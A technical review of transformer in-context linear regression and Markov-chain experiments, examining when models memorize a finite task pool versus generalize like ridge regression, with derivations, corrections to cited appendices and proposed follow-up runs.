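The correction also makes ridge a convenient reference. The inputs have no preferred direction, so ridge's average error depends only on the length of the weight vector. That length is constant along the path, so ridge's average error is too. If a model's error rises towards the middle, this must be because of what the model has learned about the pool.

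Raventós and colleagues average the error over many pairs, for pools of three sizes:

- With 2⁵ vectors, the transformer matches dMMSE along the whole path. Its error is well above that of ridge in the middle.
- With 2¹⁰ vectors, it beats dMMSE in the middle but is not yet as good as ridge.
- With 2¹⁵ vectors, just above the threshold, it is as good as ridge even in the middle, while dMMSE still fails there.

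The pool of 2¹⁰ vectors most clearly shows the difference between the pool size at which models begin to depart from dMMSE, 2⁶, and the threshold, which is at least 2¹⁴. With this pool, the model does better on new vectors than a memorizer would, but it gets worse on them with more data.

A rough calculation suggests that, for the two larger pools, the midpoint of the path is like an ordinary new vector, so the result there largely repeats the new-task test. If the two pool members that define the path are at right angles, the midpoint lies at a squared distance of between 4 and 5 from each. By the earlier estimate, a new vector of typical length has some pool member within a squared distance of about 2 when the pool holds 1,024 vectors, and about 0.9 when it holds 32,768. The pool member closest to the midpoint is therefore usually not one of the two that define the path.

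The ends of the path are not exactly pool members either. At α = 1, the vector has the direction of w⁽ⁱ⁾ but the average length of the two vectors in the pair. For Gaussian vectors in eight dimensions, its mean squared distance from w⁽ⁱ⁾ is about 0.24, almost as large as the noise variance. Small differences between a model and dMMSE near the ends of the path are therefore weak evidence of how well the model has stored the pool.

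*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* includes a similar test on noiseless data, with paths along a great circle, the shortest route between two points on a sphere. Its transformers perform about as well as dMMSE along these paths when there are few training tasks, and outperform it when there are more.

### Higher dimensions

In eight dimensions, a pool of 32,768 vectors is large enough that a new vector usually has a moderately close neighbour in the pool. In higher dimensions it usually doesn't, so Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold again at D = 16 and D = 32. They used a larger model, with 12 layers, 256-dimensional embeddings and 4 attention heads, because it has to be able to match ridge regression at D = 32. They also lowered the learning rate to 0.0001. The sequence length and the noise grow with D.

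The appendix mislabels the noise levels for the sweep. It gives σ² = 0.5, 0.707, 0.866 and 1 for D = 8, 16, 24 and 32, but these are values of σ. Their squares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which match the main text's σ² = 0.25 for D = 8 and keep the signal variance at 32 times the noise variance, as the stated design requires. Using the printed values as variances when repeating the sweep would cause the largest error at D = 8, where it would double the noise variance, reduce the ratio to 16 and lower the information bound by about 4 bits.

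The table compares the measured thresholds with that bound, which is roughly the pool size at which dMMSE itself starts to agree with ridge at the last prediction.

| D | K | σ² | Measured threshold | Pool at which dMMSE begins to agree with ridge (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.25 | about 2¹⁴ | 2²⁴ |
| 16 | 32 | 0.5 | about 2¹⁵ | 2⁴⁸ |
| 32 | 64 | 1 | about 2¹⁶ | 2⁹⁶ |

The threshold doubles each time the dimension doubles, staying at about 2,000 vectors per dimension in all three cases. Raventós and colleagues describe the growth as approximately linear. Three points, each known only to within a factor of about two, are weak evidence for an exact law, but they rule out growth anywhere near the rate in the last column. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* reports a change that also scales with the dimension, in a simplified transformer with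 linear attention. That model's reliance on memorized tasks starts to fall sharply once the pool has about one vector per dimension, instead of 2,000, so the two models are alike at most in how the threshold scales with the dimension.

In eight dimensions, the transformer changes direction at a pool 100 to 900 times smaller than dMMSE would need. The ratio depends on where in the interval the threshold lies and on whether one uses the bound or the average over random inputs. In 32 dimensions, the ratio is about 2⁸⁰, or 10²⁴. A model above the threshold therefore behaves like ridge for some reason other than ridge having become nearly optimal for its training data.

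The largest pool, 2²⁰ vectors, is above the threshold at every dimension that Raventós and colleagues tried. With this pool, dMMSE moves away from ridge on new vectors as the dimension rises, while the transformer's distance to ridge hardly changes.

By a rough calculation, with D = 32 and a pool of 2²⁰ vectors, a transformer that also behaves like ridge on the pool's own vectors could remove nearly half of its training loss by memorizing the pool. Identifying one vector in the pool takes 20 bits, and a dozen examples provide about 28, so dMMSE has usually found the right vector by then. Twelve examples give ridge no information about 20 of the 32 directions, so its expected squared error still exceeds the noise variance of 1 by at least 20. This excess shrinks with more examples, but averaged over all 64 predictions, ridge's loss is about 11, roughly 5 more than dMMSE's.

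## Is the model simply unable to store the pool?

A transformer might miss this reduction in loss because it cannot store the pool. Raventós and colleagues call it a natural conjecture that a transformer cannot memorize the whole pool once M is large enough. Some of their experiments support this explanation, and others count against it.

### Model size and weight decay

A smaller model, with 4 layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, has a diversity threshold near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 vectors, compared with about 2^14.5, or 23,000, for the main model. Widening the smaller model's embeddings or adding layers raises its threshold. A storage limit would have this effect, because a model with more room could memorize larger pools.

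Raventós and colleagues also increased weight decay over three orders of magnitude in the main model, and the threshold fell consistently. This also fits a storage limit, if decay erodes the stored vectors. But decay makes the models worse at ridge regression too. For pools above the threshold, their distance from ridge on new tasks levels off at a higher value when decay is stronger. Since decay harms both computations, we can't conclude from this experiment that it acts specifically on memory.

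A rough count makes the storage explanation look more convincing. In the GPT-2 architecture, a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, with about 4d² in attention and 8d² in the MLP. The main model therefore has about 1.57 million parameters and the small one about 197,000. A pool of M vectors in eight dimensions contains 8M numbers. At the threshold, this is about 185,000 numbers for the main model and 23,000 for the small one, or between one eighth and one ninth of the parameter count in both cases. These figures are calculated from the published model sizes and are not a result from the literature.

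The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Raventós and colleagues know each threshold only to within a factor of two, so either ratio could be anything from one sixth to one twelfth. Widening the main model also has no discernible effect on its threshold. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, so a threshold proportional to the parameter count would have quadrupled too. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits the small model but not the main one.

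The experiments in higher dimensions, which used a 12-layer model of width 256, provide another check. The table extends the count to them.

| Model | Parameters | D | Threshold | Numbers in the pool | Parameters per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 197,000 | 8 | 2^11.5 | 23,000 | 8.5 |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 1.57 million | 8 | 2^14.5 | 185,000 | 8.5 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 8 | 2^14 | 131,000 | 72 |
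| 12 layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 16 | 2^15 | 524,000 | 18 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 9.4 million | 32 | 2^16 | 2.1 million | 4.5 |

At D = 8, the 12-layer model has six times as many parameters as the main model but no higher threshold. This comparison is imperfect because the 12-layer model trained at a tenth of the learning rate, which may have slowed memorization. If a model could store only a fixed quantity of numbers, and this set the threshold, the threshold would halve each time the dimension doubled, but it doubles instead. A network with a threshold of 2 million numbers at D = 32 is unlikely to run out of storage with 131,000 at D = 8.

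In the 2-layer model of Carroll and colleagues, the boundary is at a pool of roughly 256 vectors, which contains only about 2,000 numbers, or one for every 1,300 parameters. They locate the boundary differently, so this figure is not comparable with those in the table, but a network of this size very likely has room for 2,000 numbers.

The pool also takes up little memory in principle. Storing a standard Gaussian number with mean squared error δ takes at least ½·log₂(1/δ) bits. For a total squared error of 0.1 per vector, well below the noise variance, each of the eight coordinates needs about 3.2 bits, or about 25 bits per vector. The 23,000 vectors at the main model's threshold therefore need less than 0.4 bits per model parameter.

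Using the stored vectors may be harder than storing them. To match dMMSE, the network has to work out which of 23,000 vectors fits the examples in only a few layers. It cannot give each vector its own neuron, because the main model's MLPs have only 4,096 hidden neurons in total. "Unable to store the pool" may therefore mean that the network cannot find the right vector in so few layers, or that training does not produce a way to do it.

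Memorization may also continue past the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on eight-dimensional regression with contexts of 32 examples. Even where generalization lasted through 100,000 training steps, the models' predictions moved closer to both dMMSE and ridge. A drop in errors unrelated to either predictor could explain some of this, but it does not easily explain why, with pools of 256 and 512 vectors, the models seemed to approach dMMSE faster than they approached ridge.

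### Blurred storage

A model with too little room might still hold every vector, only imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues used the smoothed dMMSE, the version with a small Gaussian cloud around each pool vector. If s² is the variance of each cloud along every coordinate, the prior is

$$p(w)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal N\bigl(w;\,w^{(i)},\,s^2I_D\bigr).$$

Multiply this by the probability of the observed targets. Up to terms that are the same for every cloud, the exponent of cloud i is

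$$-\tfrac12 w^\top A w+J_i^\top w-\frac{\lVert w^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2s^2},\qquad A=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I_D}{s^2},\qquad J_i=\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\frac{w^{(i)}}{s^2}.$$

This is quadratic in w, so each cloud remains Gaussian after the update. Its new centre is A⁻¹J_i. Completing the square leaves a constant, ½J_iᵀA⁻¹J_i − ‖w⁽ⁱ⁾‖²/2s², which determines how much probability the cloud retains. Every cloud has the same A, so the integral over w contributes the same factor to each and cancels. The posterior mean is therefore

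$$\hat w^{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_i\,A^{-1}J_i,\qquad \beta=\text{softmax}\left(\tfrac12J_i^\top A^{-1}J_i-\frac{\lVert w^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

An intermediate line in the appendix to Raventós and colleagues' paper puts J_iᵀA⁻¹J_i in the normalizing constant as a factor, when it should be in the exponent, but their final formula is correct.

The updated centre is easier to interpret in another form:

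$$A^{-1}J_i=w^{(i)}+\Bigl(X^\top X+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}I_D\Bigr)^{-1}X^\top\bigl(y-Xw^{(i)}\bigr).$$

The smoothed predictor thus starts from each pool vector and corrects it by ridge regression, with penalty σ²/s², on the part of the targets that the vector does not explain. For very narrow clouds the penalty is very large, so the correction vanishes and the formula becomes dMMSE.

In the earlier toy pool of two slopes, with a true slope of 0.3 and clouds of s² = 0.25, the smoothed estimate is 0.42 after one example, 0.39 after four and 0.33 after sixteen. The corresponding dMMSE estimates are 0.83, 1.00 and 1.00. Blurring the stored slopes lets the predictor settle on a value between them.

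Very wide clouds also give poor results, because the prior spreads far beyond the Gaussian that the pool came from. Raventós and colleagues searched by simulation for the width that performs best on new tasks. This gives the blurred-storage explanation an advantage, since nothing in training tunes a transformer's blur for new tasks. The transformer still has a lower error on new tasks than the best smoothed dMMSE for pools of 2¹³ vectors or more, a range that begins just below the main model's threshold. Evenly blurred storage therefore cannot explain how well the transformer does on new tasks with pools this large, though it remains a possible explanation for smaller pools.

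A comparison of trained parameters also suggests that models trained on large pools do more than store an imperfect copy of the pool. For each pool size, Raventós and colleagues trained four small models that differed only in which task vectors they saw, along with four models that saw a new vector in every sequence. They averaged the parameters of a finite-pool model and an unlimited-task model, then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the averaged network's loss exceeded the mean loss of the two originals. The barrier is small for pools of about 2¹³ vectors or more and large for smaller ones. Models trained on large pools are also closer in parameter space to the unlimited-task models, which have no pool to store. All the models had the same initialization, inputs and noise, which probably made low barriers more likely.

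### What a storage failure would leave unexplained

The smoothed dMMSE represents only one kind of imperfect memory, in which every vector is equally blurred in every direction. It does not test whether a model instead stores some vectors precisely and treats all other sequences as ridge regression would.

The smoothing also leaves the centres of the clouds where they were, so the smoothed prior has an average variance of about 1 + s² per coordinate instead of 1. Imperfect storage might pull the centres towards zero as it widens the clouds. For example, if the centres are at a·w⁽ⁱ⁾, with a between 0 and 1, and each cloud has variance 1 − a², the overall variance averaged over random pools is always 1. This prior gives dMMSE at a = 1 and exactly ridge at a = 0, so a model that gradually lost the individual vectors in this way would become ridge. Raventós and colleagues' test does not rule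 out this kind of forgetting.

But this example assumes the Gaussian's spread, which is part of what we need to explain. A network that failed to store the pool could do many other things, such as always using the nearest of a few hundred stored vectors. To act like ridge, the network has to keep the right overall spread while losing the individual vectors, and combine that spread correctly with the evidence in the context. A lack of room explains why the model's loss stays above dMMSE's, but not why the model ends up at ridge. Turnbull and Simon propose that the model ends up there because ridge is roughly what remains of dMMSE after its more complicated terms are removed.

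### Finite pools of Markov chains

Regression experiments usually show what a model has stored only indirectly, through its predictions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a similar problem in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and traced the parts of the network that do the memorizing. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With 10 states, a chain is a 10-by-10 table of transition probabilities. They drew M tables at random before training and generated each training sequence, up to 256 states long, from one of them.

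The generalizing predictor estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence so far. The memorizing predictor identifies which of the M chains produced the sequence and uses that chain's stored transition probabilities. As in regression, the memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the pool. The model is a 2-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings.

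For pools of fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorizes the chains without first learning to count transitions. For larger pools, it learns to count transitions, though it may memorize the chains later. Two interventions indicate that this boundary is set by the speed of learning, not by storage. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the first layer's attention to the previous state, which is part of the counting mechanism, to a tenth of its normal rate. This roughly doubled the boundary without changing the architecture. They also sped up memorization by giving the second layer's MLP the identity of the true chain, which raised the boundary about tenfold.

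The result weakens the argument from parameter count in regression. The Markov model has about 90,000 parameters. Each chain has 90 free numbers, since each of its ten sets of probabilities must add up to 1, so the 94 chains at the boundary contain about 8,500 numbers, or one eleventh of the parameter count. Two of the regression models have a similar ratio, between one ninth and one eighth, but in the Markov model the ratio comes from a race between two mechanisms. A similar ratio is therefore poor evidence that the regression models have run out of capacity.

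Gibson and colleagues also find signs of a real storage limit at much larger pools. They count a chain as memorized if the model's loss on it is more than 0.001 below the counting predictor's. They chose this margin because models trained on unlimited chains show fluctuations of about that size. Beyond roughly 256 chains, the model memorizes only some of the pool. The memorized fraction falls as the pool grows, and a straight line through the measurements reaches zero near 5,000 chains.

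A second estimate comes from the time between when the model learns to count transitions and when it begins to beat the counting predictor on the pool. This time grows roughly in proportion to 1/(M* − M)², with M* about 7,000. Both estimates are extrapolations. Gibson and colleagues note that the limit is hard to observe directly, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and the model might memorize the pool with enough training.

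To find out what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues traced how the model memorizes. The first layer converts each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second layer's attention averages these codes over the sequence, producing a task vector that identifies the chain. The second layer's MLP combines this vector with the current state to predict the next one. When they replaced the task vectors from one sequence with those from another, the model used the other sequence's transition table, as expected under this account.

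They then built a reduced network containing only these operations, so that they could vary the size of each part. In this network, the limit is the largest pool for which the training loss still beats the counting predictor:

- The limit grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, as long as that dimension is below 100, the number of entries in a transition table.
- Removing one of the two hidden layers from the MLP that reads the task vector reduces the limit about tenfold.
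- Adding a hidden layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs hardly changes the limit.

The number of chains matters even when the task vector has room for a whole transition table. With few chains, the reduced network still memorizes the pool and does badly on new chains. With many chains and a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, the same network generalizes, and the vector carries the transition statistics. In the full transformer, a separate mechanism generalizes by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and reading off what followed them. A model that cannot memorize more chains can therefore use this mechanism to predict well.

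### How much of this carries over to regression?

A weight vector has only eight coordinates, so a task vector in an embedding of 64 or 128 dimensions should be large enough to describe the task. If the regression models do have a storage limit, it more likely comes from the layers that must turn the evidence from the examples into one particular pool vector. Adding layers raised the small regression model's threshold, which fits this idea, though depth could also help in other ways. Raventós and colleagues found that extra width makes no difference, but this does not rule out a limit from depth, because they did not add layers to the main model while holding its width fixed. The 12-layer model, which is both deeper and wider, makes such a limit less likely.

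Partial memorization may also occur in regression. If a model stored a quarter of its pool and used ridge for the rest, its average error would lie between those of dMMSE and ridge. The same would be true if it stored every vector imprecisely. Scoring each pool vector separately against ridge, as Gibson and colleagues scored each chain against the counting predictor, would distinguish the two cases.

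The timing result suggests that the regression threshold may not be a storage limit. Under the inverse-square law, a pool at 90 percent of the limit takes 25 times as long to begin memorizing as a pool at half the limit. If regression behaves similarly, models trained for a fixed time will look permanently ridge-like at pool sizes they could eventually memorize.

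## Does the ridge-like solution last if training goes on?

If the regression models stay near ridge only because memorizing a large pool takes a long time, longer training should raise the diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues tested this with runs of about a billion sequences, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute their conclusion in an appendix, where they report that models keep memorizing beyond the threshold, though slowly.

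The two groups agree that with smaller pools, a model first approaches ridge and later moves to dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues replicated this pattern, which they call transient ridge, and Turnbull and Simon find the same order in kernel models given enough samples. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) also reports this shift in a three-block transformer with a small pool, where the later stage does not fully erase the earlier ability. A projection based on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the predictions, closes about half the gap to the model's best earlier performance on held-out tasks but makes the model worse on the memorized ones.

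### Two million steps

Raventós and colleagues used their small model, whose threshold is about 2^11.5 vectors, for the long runs. They trained it for 500,000 steps and, in separate runs, for 2 million, with batches of 512 sequences. The 2-million-step runs used 1.02 billion sequences, or 250,000 per vector for a pool of 4,096. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 250,000 steps, then fell linearly to zero by the end of training.

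For pools below the threshold, the distance to ridge falls until some step t\*, then rises as the model approaches dMMSE. For pools above the threshold, the distance falls throughout the run. Training four times as long did not change which pools showed which pattern.

Models above the threshold also follow nearly the same learning curve as a model that gets a new task vector in every sequence, and they finish about as close to ridge. That model has no pool to memorize, so its remaining distance from ridge is just inaccuracy. A model that had memorized much of a large pool should finish noticeably further from ridge.

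For most pools below the threshold (up to 1,024 vectors), t\* grows as M^0.47, so doubling the pool delays the turn by a factor of about 1.4. No model trained on a larger pool turned within 2 million steps, although this growth rate predicts earlier turns. For example, it predicts that a pool of 4,096 would take a little under twice as many steps to turn as a pool of 1,024. Raventós and colleagues conclude that models on the two sides of the threshold learn in different ways, and that underfitting alone does not explain the transition. They caution that their runs are finite and use a decaying learning rate.

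The break in the rule is evidence, but it is limited by the length of the run. For the larger pools, t\* is the last step, so we know only that any turn toward memorization comes later. The wait before memorization could also grow much faster than a power law as the pool size nears some limit, as it did in the Markov-chain models of Gibson and colleagues. A run of fixed length would then show t\* growing gently for small pools, followed by an apparent break.

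The break also comes slightly early. It lies just above 2¹⁰ vectors, below the small model's threshold.

Carroll and colleagues list the step at which each of their models has its lowest loss on new tasks. This step rises from about 2,600 for a pool of 16 tasks to 39,900 for a pool of 724, then jumps to 145,300 for a pool of 1,024, near the end of their 150,000-step run. A second architecture shows a similar break. Between pools of 16 and 724, the step grows as pool size to the power of about 0.7 instead of 0.47. The two exponents are not comparable, because all the minima before the jump fall within the first 50,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising and later steps changed the parameters more than earlier ones.

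In the same list, models with 362 to 724 vectors finish near ridge, but their loss on new tasks was lowest between 28,000 and 40,000 steps, so the threshold may not be sharp. The later rise in loss must be small, since Carroll and colleagues describe these models as reaching ridge and staying there. They don't settle why the models stay, but they list limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons.

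### Which sequences did the curves use?

Raventós and colleagues describe their learning curves inconsistently. In the main text, they say the curves show the distance to ridge on new tasks, but in the caption they say the curves show it on sequences from the pool, and they use that distance to define t\* and fit the exponent. The main text's description fits better with the rest of the paper, where they define the threshold on new tasks.

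The choice between pool sequences and new tasks could affect t\*. With a pool of 4,096 vectors, dMMSE has usually identified the right vector by the last prediction on a pool sequence, so its distance from ridge is about equal to ridge's extra error, roughly 0.3. On a new task, dMMSE mostly relies on a nearby pool vector, whose squared distance from the true one is about 1.4 by the earlier estimate. Subtracting ridge's error leaves a distance from ridge of about 1.1. The same amount of memorization would therefore move a model further from ridge on new tasks, and t\* would probably come earlier there. These are rough calculations, not published results.

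### Averaging two models

The weight-averaging test also supports a lasting difference. Raventós and colleagues found little loss barrier between models trained on about 2¹³ or more vectors and models trained on unlimited tasks, measuring the loss on the finite-pool model's own pool. Two networks can compute the same function with differently arranged parameters, and averaging them then usually gives a network that performs poorly. A small barrier therefore suggests that the two models' parameters are arranged similarly. At each pool size, the researchers averaged the result over 16 pairs of a finite-pool and an unlimited-task model, and they used the six possible pairs of unlimited-task models as a baseline.

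This supports the claim that models trained on large pools end up with much the same solution as models with nothing to memorize. It is weaker evidence that they would stay there, because the models in this test trained for 500,000 steps, not 2 million. We also can't tell from a small barrier between two ridge-like models whether a downhill path leads from either of them to dMMSE, which still has a lower loss on the pool.

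The small model's threshold is a pool of about 2,900 vectors, but the barrier becomes small only at around 8,000. Between these sizes, more data moves a model towards ridge, but averaging the model with an unlimited-task model still damages it.

### The case for continued memorization

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that distance to ridge should not be tracked on its own. In their regression experiment, they also track the relative distance, which runs from 0 at ridge to 1 at dMMSE. With 64 vectors, the distance to ridge shrinks and then grows, as in the other experiments. With 256 and 512 vectors, the model approaches both predictors, apparently dMMSE faster than ridge, and the relative distance keeps rising through all 100,000 steps. They think every pool size they examined would probably reach a turning point, though possibly only after very long training.

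The two experiments differ in almost every setting except the dimension:

| | Raventós and colleagues, long runs | Wurgaft and colleagues, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension D | 8 | 8 |
| Examples per sequence K | 16 | 32 |
| Noise variance σ² | 0.25 | D/256, or about 0.031 |
| Training | 2 million steps of 512 sequences | 100,000 steps of 128 sequences |
| Total sequences | 1.02 billion | 12.8 million |
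| Learning rate | rises to 0.001, then falls to zero | rises to 0.0005 over 5,000 steps, then constant |
| Main measure | distance to ridge | relative distance between ridge and dMMSE |

The lower noise and longer context change what the relative distance measures, because ridge and dMMSE now differ on pool sequences almost entirely in the early predictions, before there are enough examples to determine all eight coordinates. One example can provide up to about 4 bits about the weight vector, compared with 2.5 in the original setting, so about three examples can identify a vector in a pool of 512. At the last prediction, with 31 examples, least squares has an extra error of only about 0.01, compared with 0.33 in the original setting.

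### How both measurements can be right

Some algebra shows how a model can approach ridge while it memorizes. Write G for the ridge prediction and M for the dMMSE prediction, as in the formula for relative distance, and split the model's prediction h into three parts:

$$h=G+a\,(M-G)+e.$$

Here a is how far the model has moved from ridge towards dMMSE, and e is an error uncorrelated with the difference between them. Let Δ² be the mean squared difference between the two predictors and ε² the mean square of e. Then

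$$d(h,G)=a^2\Delta^2+\varepsilon^2,\qquad d(h,M)=(1-a)^2\Delta^2+\varepsilon^2.$$

Substituting these into the formula for relative distance gives exactly a, because ε² cancels.

Suppose Δ² = 1, and the model starts with a = 0 and ε² = 0.05. Its distance to ridge is 0.05 and its distance to dMMSE is 1.05. With more training, a rises to 0.1 and ε² falls to 0.02, so the distances become 0.03 and 0.83. The model has moved a tenth of the way to dMMSE, but its distance to ridge has fallen. Moving toward dMMSE adds only a²Δ² to the distance to ridge, which is very small when a is small, so that distance is a poor way to detect early memorization.

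The distance to ridge can therefore fall while the relative distance rises, even in the same run. On pool sequences, the distance to dMMSE equals the model's excess training loss, so a model gets closer to dMMSE whenever its training loss falls, even if it is only getting better at ridge regression. The rise in relative distance is the informative result in the appendix, because a smaller ε² cannot produce it.

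Wurgaft and colleagues name Euclidean distance in one place and mean squared error in another. If the distance is Euclidean rather than squared, the relative distance no longer equals a exactly. But a smaller ε² would still lower it for a model nearer to ridge, so the conclusion holds.

An increase in *a* doesn't prove that the model is storing individual vectors, because a model that adjusted ridge regression to the mean and covariance of its pool would also move slightly towards dMMSE. But even that adjustment would mean the model was learning something about its pool. If it happened above the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, it would contradict them, since they say that more sequences per task do not make the model overspecialize to its pool there.

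### Two meanings of the threshold

The appendix does not show this, because the two groups use "threshold" differently. Wurgaft and colleagues count a pool as past the threshold if generalization lasts through their 100,000 steps, while Raventós and colleagues require that more data bring the model closer to ridge regression. Pools of 256 and 512 tasks are well below the small model's threshold of about 2,900, and in the long runs, models with pools of this size eventually stopped behaving like ridge regression.

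The amount of training matters too. The appendix experiment used 12.8 million sequences, which is 25,000 steps at a batch size of 512, or a little over 1 percent of the long run. A model that still looks like ridge at this point may be in the early part of a transient. Both groups would expect the slow drift towards dMMSE for pools of 256 and 512.

The experiments use different models and noise levels, so 512 vectors could in principle be above the threshold for the model in the appendix. Showing this would take at least one run with more data. Wurgaft and colleagues trained on pools of up to 4,096 vectors, but they report a faster approach to dMMSE only for the smaller pools.

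The papers disagree about what would happen if training continued past the end of the runs. Raventós and colleagues extrapolate to a sharp transition, with models above the threshold converging fully to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues extrapolate to eventual memorization, although their theory allows the training time needed to become infinite when the memorizing and ridge predictors make nearly the same predictions. In eight dimensions, those predictions still differ clearly at 2¹⁵ vectors, so this exception does not cover pools just above the main model's threshold.

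### What learning-rate decay does

Wurgaft and colleagues found that models trained with a constant learning rate often stop short of dMMSE. The relative distance levels off below 1, though their theory predicts that it reaches 1 whenever dMMSE has the lower loss. They compare this to a known result about Gibbs sampling, a method of drawing random samples, in which slowly lowering the temperature makes the sampler more likely to settle on the best solution. Lowering the learning rate might have a similar effect on training.

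They tried this in the urn and regression problems, and the models moved closer to full memorization. In regression, with contexts of 16 examples, it worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises, but failed with 5,000. In some conditions the plateau also came back when training continued longer.

The warm-up may matter because it changes the learning rate throughout training. The appendix on training details describes the decay as inverse square root. In the usual form of this schedule, the learning rate after the warm-up is the peak rate times the square root of the ratio of the warm-up length to the current step. A warm-up ten times as long would therefore keep the rate about three times as high for the rest of the run. This is an inference from the standard formula and was not tested. The appendix that reports the results instead calls the decay "inverse-squared",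 which would almost stop learning, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which schedule was used.

Wurgaft and colleagues did their longest training runs on the urn problem. Models trained with decay switched from generalizing to memorizing within 2 million steps on pools of 256 urns and within 10 million steps on pools of 512. The last changes they observed came later than their theory predicted, and they suggest that the effect of decay weakens over time. These runs show that a model can generalize for a very long time before it memorizes, but only in a problem simpler than regression and at modest pool sizes.

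Learning-rate decay also makes the long regression runs harder to interpret. As the learning rate falls, the parameters fluctuate less, which reduces ε² and with it the distance to ridge. The steady fall in distance above the threshold could therefore hide a small rise in a. Near the end of the run, the learning rate is so low that a model could hardly change its solution even if further training favoured memorization. The unlimited-task models had the same schedule, so comparing against them limits how large a hidden rise could be, but it cannot exclude a small one.

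### A run that would decide it

A first check could use saved models from the long runs, with no new training. For a pool above the threshold, it would compare the model's loss on the pool with ridge's loss on the same sequences. If the model's loss is lower by more than chance allows, the model must be using information about the pool. A higher loss would be inconclusive, because ordinary inaccuracy could hide a small amount of memorization.

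A decisive experiment would train the small model with the original noise and context length on pools of about 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ vectors, recording the value of a on pool sequences and the distance to ridge on new tasks. It would also need a control: an unlimited-task model trained on the same schedule and scored against the dMMSE predictor of a pool it never trained on. The control's value of a should stay near zero, and any drift would show how much of the effect comes from the measurement.

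The main run should keep the learning rate constant for a long time, because a rate that falls to zero stops learning. A constant rate can also produce a plateau, so short side runs should start from several points along the main run, with the rate decaying to zero. These would show what the model had learned without the noise. If a is higher in each successive side run at pool sizes above 2¹², and the distance to ridge eventually rises, the threshold depends on training time. If a stays level while the main run becomes ten times longer, the ridge-like solution is at least far more stable than Wurgaft and colleagues suggest.

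A run ten times as long as the existing long run would use about 10 billion sequences. Raventós and colleagues report that each training run took about four hours on a small TPU (Google's AI chip) machine. If that figure applies to their standard 128 million sequences, the longer run would take about 320 hours, or two weeks, for each pool size, and probably less with the small model. No finite run can rule out later memorization. But Wurgaft and colleagues could fit their theory to the smaller pools and predict when models trained on each larger pool should start to memorize. A model that stayed near ridge well past that time would be evidence against the theory.

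## Can a preference for simple predictors explain the choice?

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity, and so expect models to eventually memorize the pool. Ridge regression is a short procedure that is the same for every pool. dMMSE predicts pool sequences more accurately, but any implementation of it must contain all M vectors. If a network starts out biased towards short procedures and loses that bias only as evidence accumulates, it should act like ridge regression at first and then like dMMSE, with the switch coming later for larger pools.

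### From two assumptions to a formula

Their model follows rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under stated limits. An idealized learner considers two hypotheses, dMMSE and ridge. It gives each a probability that depends on the training sequences so far, and predicts with the weighted average:

$$h=p\,f_{\text{dMMSE}}+(1-p)\,f_{\text{ridge}},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

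η is the log-odds in favour of dMMSE. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 3 dMMSE has about 95 percent of the weight. Each predictor averages over weight vectors within a sequence. The weight p is used in a second average, over the two predictors, and changes only with training.

By Bayes' rule, η is the prior log-odds plus how much better dMMSE accounts for the training data than ridge does. Wurgaft and colleagues make one assumption about each term.

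For the prior, they assume that networks favour simple solutions. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it, and a standard prior from algorithmic information theory gives the predictor a probability proportional to 2^−K. They use 2^−(K^β) instead, with β as a free parameter, because a transformer need not pay for program length at the same rate as a computer. The prior log-odds are then −C(M), where

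$$C(M)=\ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\text{dMMSE}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

For the data, let ΔL(M) be the amount by which ridge's average loss on pool sequences exceeds dMMSE's. A learner that made full use of n sequences would gain n·ΔL(M) in log-odds. Networks learn less from each sequence, and their loss typically falls as a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α after N steps. Adding up the part of the loss above L(∞) gives

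$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

so they set the effective number of sequences to γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice as much evidence. Putting the two parts together gives

$$\eta(N,M)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-C(M).$$

The step from the loss curve to the effective number of sequences, γ, is loose. The derivation divides the summed loss by one predictor's average loss to get γ, then uses the same γ for both predictors. If each predictor kept its own γ, its average loss would cancel, and the evidence term would disappear from η. The power law therefore motivates the shape of the formula but doesn't strictly imply it.

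### Measuring complexity with file compressors

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues take the Python code, remove comments and extra white space, and add any arrays the code needs, which for dMMSE hold the pool. They replace the array entries with successive differences, run four standard compressors (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd), and keep the smallest result.

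In regression, this is little more than counting the vectors. Ridge takes a few lines of code regardless of the pool. dMMSE takes a few lines plus 8M random numbers when D = 8, and compressors can hardly shrink random numbers. dMMSE's complexity is therefore close to a constant plus a fixed number of bits per vector.

### When should memorization take over?

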